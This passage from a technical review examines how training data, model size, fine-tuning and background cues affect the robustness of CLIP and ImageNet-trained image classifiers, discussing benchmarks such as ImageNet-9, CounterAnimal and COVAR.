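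Mixing data sources diluted the advantages of each. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from the LAION web collection fell between the models trained on 15 million images from either one. A model trained on all 30 million images fell on almost the same line as the 15-million mixture, which is further evidence that amount alone doesn't move the line. As the share of YFCC images changed, the line shifted smoothly from one source's to the other's. A model trained on a varied dataset can therefore be less robust on a particular kind of picture than one trained on a narrower dataset that contains more of that kind.

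These were small models, and the largest public test of amount came from Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained CLIP models with five sizes of image encoder on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images. They also varied the number of training examples shown, counting repeats, from 3 billion to 34 billion. Errors fell as a power of the compute used in training:

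*E* = *kC*<sup>α</sup>,

where *E* is the error rate, *C* is the compute, *k* is a constant and α is negative. For the LAION models, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on average over several unusual sets. Ten times the compute would thus remove about 22% of the errors on ImageNet and 26% on the unusual images. For OpenAI's models, α was −0.16 and −0.24, which works out to 31% and 42%.

More compute helped on both kinds of image. For the LAION models it helped almost equally on each, so the ratio between the two error rates falls by only about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute. For OpenAI's models the ratio falls by about 17%, though that fit uses only three models. Cherti and colleagues used the same encoder designs as OpenAI and nearly the same training recipe, so they suspect the data explains the difference, but they couldn't check because OpenAI's images are private. A comparison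 of two models with the same L/14 design also points to the data. OpenAI's scored 75.5% on ImageNet after training on 400 million images, and LAION's scored 75.2% after training on 2 billion.

Too few parameters, too few images or too little training could also limit the gain from increasing the others. Small encoders did no better with 2 billion images than with 400 million until training reached 34 billion examples, counting repeats. The larger L/14 hardly improved when trained longer on the same 400 million images, but it did improve when trained longer on 2 billion.

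Later comparisons agree that the choice of images matters, though they test other things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared four L/14 CLIP models trained on different datasets and found that selecting images carefully improved robustness to deliberate attacks and image corruption more than adding images did. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar view about reliance on backgrounds.

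### Whether the ImageNet line is a fair yardstick

Fang's and Nguyen's comparisons use a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet. As the YFCC example from Shi and colleagues showed, a model tends to look robust whenever the "usual" test set doesn't match its training data. Their remedy is to build a second usual test set from the web data and predict accuracy on unusual images from both:

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*<sub>x</sub> logit *x* + *w*<sub>y</sub> logit *y* + *b*).

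Here *x* and *y* are the accuracies on the two usual sets; *w*<sub>x</sub>, *w*<sub>y</sub> and *b* are fitted numbers; and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Because the fit uses two accuracies instead of one, it is a plane rather than a line.

Shi and colleagues trained models on 15 million LAION images. When they used ImageNet as the only usual set, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.0 points over four unusual sets. When they used both usual sets, the average was zero, and effective robustness on ObjectNet fell from 4.2 points to 1.8. For models trained on YFCC, the same change lowered the average from 2.6 points to 0.8 and the ObjectNet figure from 3.3 to 1.3. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

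This is a strong objection to calling CLIP's training method robust, but a much weaker one to the claim that web data help, since the adjustment doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on unusual photographs. A test set drawn from LAION probably includes some of the drawings and odd photographs that set LAION apart from ImageNet, so accuracy on it already measures part of the skill in question. If CLIP's advantage comes from its training mix, that advantage should disappear after adjusting for accuracy on the same mix. On this reading, Shi's result and Fang's are compatible.

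The method requires knowing what a model was trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP. The fit is least precise on ObjectNet, where the plane's predictions are off by about 2 points on average, roughly as much as the advantage that remains.

### Lookalikes and shared styles in the training data

Web collections might also contain the test images themselves, or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP was more accurate on test images that resembled images in LAION. It classified 35% of test drawings correctly when LAION contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-duplicate. They measured similarity by comparing the vectors that a CLIP encoder produces for the test image and the LAION image.

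Their pruning experiment removed every LAION image that was closer to a test picture than any ImageNet image was. For ObjectNet, this removed only 266,025 of about 201 million images, and the retrained model's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.0% to 43.7%. For ImageNet-Sketch, it removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so most of CLIP's advantage remained.

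But removing lookalikes doesn't remove a whole style. A training set without any close match to a sketch of a dog may still have thousands of sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers to tell photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. They used these classifiers to estimate that at least 6.4% of the images in the pruned dataset were still renditions, and to assemble 57 million LAION images that were almost all photographs.

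On seven test sets of renditions, a CLIP model trained on those photographs averaged 22.0%, while one trained on a random 57 million LAION images averaged 40.7%. On five sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, they averaged 36.9% and 37.6% and had similar effective robustness. The gap on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million.

CLIP therefore learned much of its skill with drawings from drawings, and more photographs don't replace them. Its advantage on ObjectNet must come from the photographs, since it remains when the drawings are removed. Nobody yet knows which photographs are responsible. One test would be to remove all overhead views, or all objects in odd rooms, from the training data and retrain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left domains other than renditions to future work and warned that some would be hard to define. Until such tests are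 done, "variety" only means whatever web photographs have that ImageNet lacks. The controlled experiments also used about 200 million images or fewer, which is small by current standards.

### What fine-tuning does to the gain

CLIP's robustness advantage shrinks once the model is adapted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen vectors. It beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was 3.8 points worse on ObjectNet and 4.7 points worse on ImageNet-R. Among the unusual test sets, accuracy clearly rose only on ImageNet-V2, which was built with ImageNet's own procedure. Classifiers fitted to a few examples per class were less robust than zero-shot CLIP but more robust than the one fitted to the full training set, and their robustness fell as the number of examples grew.

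Andreassen and colleagues tracked networks pretrained on JFT while fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on both usual and unusual images rose throughout, but it rose faster on ImageNet. None of the remedies they tried kept robustness high at high ImageNet accuracy.

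A later remedy averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. In Shi and colleagues' tests on ObjectNet, ordinary fine-tuning left CLIP models 3 to 4 points below the ImageNet line, while averaging the weights left them about 2 points above it. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what should count as an averaged network's training data.

The amount of pretraining data seems to matter more for fine-tuned models than for zero-shot ones. Andreassen and colleagues pretrained on random fractions of JFT and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness rose with the amount of data before levelling off. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also found that quantity was the main influence. Using a quarter as many classes with four times as many images in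 each made no difference to robustness. Their main test was recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

These findings seem to contradict the rule that training on a random subset of the data leaves effective robustness unchanged. The rule probably doesn't apply here because it describes models trained and tested on the same kind of data. Pretraining images come from outside the task, so with more of them the model learns more that it could not have learned from the fine-tuning set.

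However, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that models pretrained on 2 billion LAION images could be less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated sets when the fine-tuning set was small. The fine-tuning method also matters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods on six sets of training images. Training only a final linear layer gave the lowest robustness to new kinds of images, at 61% on average, and fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest, at 73%. This doesn't contradict the loss that Andreassen and colleagues found, because a network can become more accurate on unusual images while losing its advantage over the line.

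## Background cues, from ImageNet-9 to CounterAnimal

The background is one of the easier factors to study alone, because an experimenter can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this to measure how much ImageNet classifiers depend on an object's surroundings. They built ImageNet-9 by grouping part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures per class.

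### Swapping the background

ImageNet comes with boxes marking the objects in many of its pictures. Xiao and colleagues used a program to trace an object's outline inside its box, then cut the object out. For backgrounds, they took the largest strip of a picture outside the box and repeated it until it filled the frame.

They pasted the objects onto two main kinds of background. In the Mixed-Same set, the background comes from another picture of the same class, so a bird may get a different bird's sky. In Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class, so the bird may get a road. Then

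background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Mixed-Same is needed as a control because cutting and pasting itself damages the pictures, for example by leaving rough edges. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 96.2% of the original pictures right, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Accuracy drops about 20 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but only 6.0 of those points come from having the wrong kind of background.

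Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds hold a lot of information about the label. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class instead of the object's.

Among five ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones had smaller background gaps, from 13.6 points for the least accurate to 7.8 for the most accurate. But the most accurate network's error rate was lower by roughly the same proportion on both test sets. The least accurate network made 1.45 times as many errors on Mixed-Rand as on Mixed-Same (43.9% against 30.3%), and the most accurate made 1.53 times as many (22.4% against 14.6%). The most accurate network was also slightly better at naming the class from the background alone, so it still used that information.

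Using up to 16 times as many training pictures of the same kind raised accuracy without noticeably shrinking the gap. Training a network with finer labels, 144 classes instead of nine, cut the gap by 2.3 points, to 13.3. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained on just the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference, but they left open the possibility that pictures of other classes help. That would fit later evidence from CLIP that the mix of images matters more than the number. Training on pictures with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy on unedited pictures.

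### Pretrained encoders on pasted backgrounds

Web-scale pretraining has raised Mixed-Rand scores a lot. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.1% for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and 91.9% for CLIP ViT-L/14, which has a much larger encoder. Both learned from the same images, so the difference comes from the encoder. The paper doesn't report the background gap, because it tested only Mixed-Rand.

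*LeVLJEPA*, from July 2026, compared three image encoders trained with different image-text objectives, fitting a linear classifier to each encoder's frozen vectors on unedited ImageNet-9 pictures. Compared with the unedited test pictures, accuracy dropped by 6.0 to 7.0 points on Mixed-Same and by 17.2 to 18.7 points on Mixed-Rand. Subtracting the first drop from the second gives background gaps of 11.1 to 12.1 points. The paper's own method had the smallest drop on Mixed-Rand, but the encoder trained with SigLIP's objective had a slightly smaller gap.

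These gaps are nearly twice that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 2020. The linear classifier is a more likely reason than a decline in the models themselves, because it learned from pictures of nine classes whose backgrounds help to predict the label. The fairer comparison is with the ResNet-50 trained on those nine classes, which had a gap of 14.3 points.

*ImageNet-BG* (2025), a newer benchmark, places cut-out ImageNet objects on photographs of real scenes, on textures, and on plain white, black or noisy backgrounds. ConvNeXt-L was the most robust of the popular pretrained models tested, but its accuracy still fell by up to 6.4% on real backgrounds.

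### Cues that trigger a label without the object

ImageNet-9 tests whether the wrong background can make a model misclassify a clearly visible object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a cue could produce the label with no object in the picture. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures. Several networks trained on ImageNet labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including pictures of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti alone produced the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves produced "koala".

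Neuhaus and colleagues found these cues by looking for the main ways a network's internal vectors varied within each class. Two people then checked whether each variation showed the object or something else. This gave 322 harmful cues in 233 classes. For each of 100 cues, the researchers collected 75 real photographs that contained the cue but not the object.

Each model's score measures how well its class probability separates the two kinds of picture. For hummingbirds and feeders, it is the chance that the model gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder. The overall score averages this chance over the 100 cues. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that can't separate the pictures at all scores 0.5.

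| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, reduced the models' reliance on the cues, but fine-tuning on standard ImageNet brought some of it back. Swin-B, another standard design, was an exception, as its score rose from 0.808 to 0.877 with fine-tuning.

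The loss from fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning replaces the list of possible answers. A model with 21,000 classes can answer "flag" when shown a flag without a flagpole. After fine-tuning, "flag" is no longer an option, so the model may give "flagpole" a higher probability even if its encoder has hardly changed.

The same point helps explain why the larger dataset improved results. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it learns to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. LAION-2B has more than a hundred times as many images, but a CLIP ViT-L/14 pretrained on it and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912, against 0.914 for a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The distinctions in the labels seem to have mattered more than the number of images.

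A model can score high and still fail seriously. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for the class "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures without a quill as "quill". A high score only requires the model to be somewhat more confident when a quill is present. The model also labelled every ice hockey picture without a puck as "puck". The puck is usually tiny or invisible in the training pictures, so the network probably never learned what one looks like.

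Zero-shot CLIP seems to avoid some of these shortcuts. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested CLIP models on 50 of Neuhaus's cues and on others they found themselves. Zero-shot classification separated real examples from misleading ones better than linear classifiers trained on the same encoders' vectors. Because the encoders were identical, the linear classifiers' extra reliance on the cues must have come from the labelled pictures used to train them.

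Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the vectors of a CLIP-style model for skin images, and it learned to associate a red tint with harmless lesions. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

### How CounterAnimal was built

Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet-trained classifiers fell for its cue. A test set like that is good at finding the shortcuts that ImageNet teaches, but models trained on web images may have learned different ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that such tests make CLIP look more robust than it is. They built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own errors, in four steps:

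1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, for animals whose names are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using categories such as snow, grass, water, sky and tree.
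4. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that animal, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The CLIP model in the last step, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, chose among the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The finished test has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

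Photos of polar bears show the kind of failure Wang and colleagues were looking for. The selecting model recognised 97.6% of the bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. These are ordinary photographs, without the pasted edges of the ImageNet-9 pictures.

All the CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group, not only the one used for selection. These included OpenAI's models, which were trained on different data.

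### Larger encoders, more data and filtered data

The LAION-2B models are the most useful for studying size because they were all trained on the same set of about 2 billion images. In the table, B, L, H, G and bigG are encoders of increasing size, and the largest has roughly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Encoder | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Accuracy drop | Easy errors | Hard errors | Error ratio |
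|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 points | 26.82% | 46.82% | 1.75 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 points | 17.77% | 33.73% | 1.90 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 points | 14.26% | 26.87% | 1.88 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 points | 13.19% | 26.68% | 2.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 points | 12.43% | 23.04% | 1.85 |

ViT-B/16 misclassified 26.82% of the easy photographs and 46.82% of the hard ones, a ratio of 1.75. For ViT-bigG/14, the error rates were 12.43% and 23.04%, a ratio of 1.85. The larger encoder made 54% fewer errors on the easy photographs and 51% fewer on the hard ones. The accuracy drop almost halved, from 20.0 to 10.6 points, but the error rate was still nearly twice as high on the hard photographs.

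Wang and colleagues compared accuracy drops and concluded that larger CLIP models are more robust to these backgrounds. They said that an analysis of effective robustness supported the same conclusion. The table allows a rough version of that analysis. If the gap between easy and hard accuracy on the logit scale had stayed the same as for ViT-B/16, ViT-bigG/14 would have scored about 74.6% on the hard photographs. It actually scored 77.0%. On this estimate, about 2.4 of the 24 points it gained over ViT-B/16 on the hard photographs go beyond what would be expected from its higher general accuracy, which is a small but real improvement.

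Adding more data of the same kind did little to reduce the drop. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced it only from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's models of the same designs, trained on a fifth as many images as the LAION-2B models, had smaller drops of 16.5 and 15.1 points.

Filtered data helped more. With ViT-L/14, the drop was 16.0 points after training on LAION-2B, but 9.4 after DataComp-1B and 10.2 after DFN-2B, two web collections with more strictly screened images. The error ratios were 1.90, 1.88 and 2.11, respectively. Filtering, like adding parameters, cut errors on both groups but did not reduce the hard photographs' share of the errors.

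Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why adding similar data might not help. In their simplified model, each picture has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two features. The object feature averages *y* and has variance σ². The background feature averages μ for backgrounds associated with +1 and −μ for those associated with −1. The background matches the label in a share *p* of the training pictures. Linear versions of CLIP's encoders learn from these pictures and their captions.

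As the number of training pictures grows, the error rate on test pictures with a misleading background is at least 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign of κ is the sign of

(1 + σ²) − (2μ*p* − 1).

The first term can be read as the object's influence and the second as the background's. If the background is prominent, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2, and *p* is close to 1, the difference is about zero or negative, and the model gets at least about half of the misleading pictures wrong. Adding pictures with the same *p* doesn't change the difference, but using a more varied set, with a lower *p*, increases it. Real encoders are not linear and use many more than two features, so the proof can't be used to predict the size of the drop in a real model.

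### Whether ImageNet-trained models are less affected

Wang and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP on this test. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored 85.0% on the easy photographs and 75.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 10.0 points. The LAION-2B ViT-H/14 was about as accurate on the easy photographs but dropped 12.6 points. This is the opposite of the result on unusual ImageNet pictures, where CLIP is usually well ahead.

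The difference is smaller for other pairs of models. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 81.4% on the easy photographs and 66.1% on the hard ones, and the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 scored 82.2% and 66.3%. ImageNet-trained models also had higher error rates on the hard photographs, by a factor of 1.67 for the ViT-B/16 and 1.83 for the ResNet-50. Backgrounds that are unusual for CLIP evidently tend to be difficult for ImageNet-trained models too.

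The way the test was built may account for much of the remaining difference. The test used a CLIP model to choose the animals and to determine which of their backgrounds counted as hard, so that model's chance errors became part of the definition of "hard". That model's drop of 30.2 points was the largest of any model's. Other CLIP models probably share many of its weaknesses, while ImageNet-trained models are less likely to. If an ImageNet-trained model had been used instead, the comparison might well have favoured CLIP.

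Wang and colleagues chose CLIP because they wanted to find its shortcuts, and they excluded LAION-400M and ViT-B/32 when studying the effects of size and data. The test is therefore better evidence that CLIP has weaknesses of its own than that ImageNet-trained models are more robust overall.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

The easy and hard photographs show different animals, so more than the background can differ between them. The easy flamingos are on water and the hard ones are against the sky, where a flamingo is usually flying, with wings spread and legs stretched out behind. Likewise, the vultures in trees are probably perched. A model might fail on these photographs because of the pose, even if it ignored the background.

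Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the background from both groups. They used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions, then placed each region on plain grey, cropped it and enlarged it to full size. CLIP classified every region, and they kept the one for which it gave the correct label the highest probability. A practical classifier wouldn't have the correct label, but using it here helps ensure that CLIP is classifying the animal.

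Removing the background reduced the gap between the groups from 15.0 points to 8.5 for CLIP ViT-L/14, which suggests that the background caused only part of it. The gap was similar, at 8.8 points, when the procedure chose regions by the confidence of several CLIP models instead of by the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

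Another test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a map of the object's location as an extra input. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker evidence against background effects, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole background and the map only guides its attention.

The 6.5 points removed in the grey-background test don't measure background reliance cleanly either. As in Borji's test on ObjectNet, cropping also enlarges the object, which by itself might help more on the hard photographs. But the segmentation may have left some grass or branches in front of the animal. The background probably accounts for a substantial part of the gap, perhaps near half for this model. The region analysis of the same photographs by Agarwal and colleagues also found that accuracy on the two groups is a poor measure of background reliance.

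The same uncertainty applies to the LAION-2B table, where part of the fall from 20.0 to 10.6 points may come from larger encoders handling unusual poses better. Repeating the grey-background test on all five encoders would show how much each part of the gap shrank, but nobody appears to have done this.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a harsher version of CounterAnimal, in which a classifier must learn to separate two similar animals, such as a ptarmigan and a prairie-chicken. In the training photographs, one animal appears only in one setting, such as snow, and the other only in a different one, such as grass. The test includes photographs with the settings reversed, so a classifier that learned the setting instead of the animal will get them wrong. Because the photographs come from CounterAnimal, differences in pose may also contribute to the errors.

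### Words inside the picture

Web pretraining has also taught models to use written words. Web captions often repeat text visible in the image, such as a shop's name or a book's title, so a model that matches images to captions benefits from reading. This shortcut can mislead the model when the words don't match the object, as when a box with "teapot" printed on it contains a lamp.

Dreyer and colleagues found such errors by splitting CLIP's image vectors into learned components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few components from a list of 30,000. They then estimated how much each component contributed to the match between an image and a class name. They flagged components that contributed far more to a wrong but confident match than they normally did for real members of the class, and inspected the images by hand.

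The search found 232 kinds of failure in a CLIP ViT-B/16. In 21 of them, text in the image misled the model, and another 57 involved misleading visual cues. Words with two meanings, such as "crane", caused 76, and compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", caused 78. These counts don't measure how often each failure happens in use.

Text in an image can also mislead ImageNet-trained networks, though probably not through its meaning. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that adding a watermark to ImageNet's test pictures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A classifier trained only on labels treats a watermark as a visual pattern that happens to occur with some classes. A CLIP-style model can also match the meaning of a word in the image to a class name.

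Larger models were less easily misled, but the problem remained. Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP models from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 and found that the larger ones were better at telling real members of a class from misleading pictures. The largest model was also trained on a different image collection, so its advantage can't be attributed to its size alone.

Prompting with a phrase such as "an image of a teapot" instead of the bare word "teapot" also made the models less likely to confuse written words with objects, probably because the bare word resembles the writing in the picture. Linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors handled text better than zero-shot classification did. The vectors therefore already contained much of the information needed to tell a word from the object it names, but zero-shot classification failed to use it.

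In the earlier comparison, the linear classifiers relied more on misleading visual cues, so each way of using the encoder reduced one kind of shortcut but left more of another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports a similar trade-off in methods designed to remove shortcuts. Reducing a model's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on others.

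## Separating background errors from object-size and viewpoint errors in CLIP models

Pose and background change together in CounterAnimal's photographs, so Agarwal and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the part of the picture that produced it. They also built COVAR, a set of 396,000 edited pictures in which background, object size and viewpoint vary separately.

### Tracing an answer to part of the picture

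Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a vector for each. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture 224 pixels wide into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and attention weights set how much each patch contributes. The final class token gives the image vector that CLIP compares with the class names.

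The attribution method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), has five steps:

1. Sort the patches into seven groups with similar vectors. In a photograph of a frog in a pond, one group might cover the frog and another the water.
2. Hide one group by setting its attention weights to zero, so that the class token collects nothing from it.
3. Measure how much the match between the picture and the predicted class name falls.
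4. Do the same for the other groups, and divide each fall by the sum of all the falls.
5. Compare the resulting map with an outline of the object. If the influential regions lie mostly outside it, the error counts as background-driven.

In symbols, the weight of group *k* is

*w*<sub>k</sub> = (*s* − *s*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> (*s* − *s*<sub>j</sub>),

where *s* is the similarity between the image vector and the class-name vector, and *s*<sub>k</sub> is the similarity with group *k* hidden. Suppose CLIP calls the frog a "water snake" with a similarity of 0.30. Hiding the water lowers this to 0.22, hiding the frog lowers it to 0.28, and hiding anything else changes nothing. The water then gets a weight of 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8 and the frog gets 0.2, so the error is background-driven.

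The outlines come from GroundedSAM, a program that finds and traces whatever a text prompt names. Agarwal and colleagues checked it on 12,419 ImageNet pictures that already had outlines and found an average overlap of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Their prompt asks for the class name and "foreground objects", so a bucket next to a polar bear counts as foreground. "Background" means scenery such as water or grass, so the method does not count errors caused by neighbouring objects as background errors.

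If an error comes from the foreground, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do. This separates near misses from serious mistakes.

To check that the highlighted regions matter, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time. Accuracy fell faster with CCI's ranking than with any of the older methods they tried. This is good evidence that CCI finds regions the model uses, but weaker evidence that it measures the background's share correctly. On misclassified pictures from Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, CCI gave the background an average weight of 0.16, while an older method, TextSpan, gave it 0.04. Because the two methods' estimates differ fourfold, comparing models is safer than relying on any single figure.

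The description of step 2 is also inconsistent: in the paper, the method hides patches at every layer of the encoder, but in the supplement it hides them only at the last. By the last layer, the visible patches have already absorbed information from the hidden ones, so hiding the frog there would not fully remove information about it.

### What went wrong on CounterAnimal

Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah, were far more common, at 60.4% on CounterAnimal as a whole and 46.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

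Background-driven errors make up similar shares of all errors in the two groups, but the hard photographs have a higher error rate. Multiplying each share by its group's error rate gives about 2.0 background-driven errors per 100 easy photographs and 3.4 per 100 hard ones. The hard backgrounds caused more of these errors, but the increase explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two groups.

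This estimate is much lower than the one from the grey-background test by Rubinstein and colleagues, which closed over two fifths of the gap for a larger CLIP model. That test removed all of the background's influence, and its cropping also enlarged the animal. CCI counts an error as background-driven only if most of the influence comes from outside the animal. If the surroundings decide a close choice between jaguar and cheetah but the spotted coat still accounts for most of the match, CCI counts the error as a confusion between similar species. The background's real contribution probably lies between the two estimates.

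### How COVAR changes one factor at a time

To make COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including zebras, slugs, dishwashers and warplanes. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed each object in front of 20 new backgrounds, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room. This gave 33,000 pictures.

They then made 11 more versions of each picture. Four have a smaller object, two show it from a new viewpoint, and the others are mirrored, upside down, rotated by up to 45 degrees, cropped or shifted. With the 33,000 originals, that comes to 396,000 pictures. They made the new viewpoints with Zero123+, a model that generates other views of an object from one photograph. To make the objects smaller, they used an image generator to add scenery around the picture, up to eight times its original size, with the object left in the centre.

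The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points when only the background changed. The drop exceeded 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams), but was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. Shrinking the object lowered accuracy for every class. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant near a railway track but classified it as a freight car when the elephant was small.

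The workshop version by Agarwal and colleagues makes clear that the published background figures are shares of errors, so the table multiplies each share by the error rate to get background-driven errors per 100 pictures. It covers nine of the 18 models tested, and the name after each encoder is its training dataset.

| Encoder | Accuracy, new background only | Accuracy, new viewpoint | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors per 100, new background only | Same, new viewpoint | Same, smaller object |
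|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 6.8 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2% | 30.1% | 31.0% | 6.5 | 12.7 | 23.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 6.8 | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 10.4 | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 6.3 | 11.4 | 22.2 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 5.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 |
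| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 7.3 | 11.3 | 29.8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 7.5 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 63.2% | 35.9% | 38.2% | 6.0 | 11.2 | 18.2 |

For example, ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B got 69.9% of the pictures with smaller objects wrong, and 35.5% of those errors were background-driven, or 24.8 per 100 such pictures.

A new viewpoint and a smaller object both roughly halve accuracy, but the errors differ. A new viewpoint hardly changes the share of errors traced to the background. For the LAION-2B ViT-L/14, that share is 16.9% when only the background is new, 17.1% with a new viewpoint and 35.5% with a smaller object. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that viewpoint errors reflect a general weakness in recognising the object, while shrinking the object makes the model rely more on the scene.

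The conclusion about small objects is less certain, because CCI would probably find more background-driven errors there even if the model relied on the scene no more than before. A small object fills only a few patches, so nearly any influential region will lie mostly outside its outline. If the eightfold enlargement applies to the picture's width, an object that filled half the frame ends up about 14 pixels wide, less than one patch of ViT-B/16. The grouping step may then merge the object with the grass around it. If the model can't make out an elephant, it can only use the railway to classify the picture, so the answer "freight car" may reflect a failure to see the object rather than a preference for the background.

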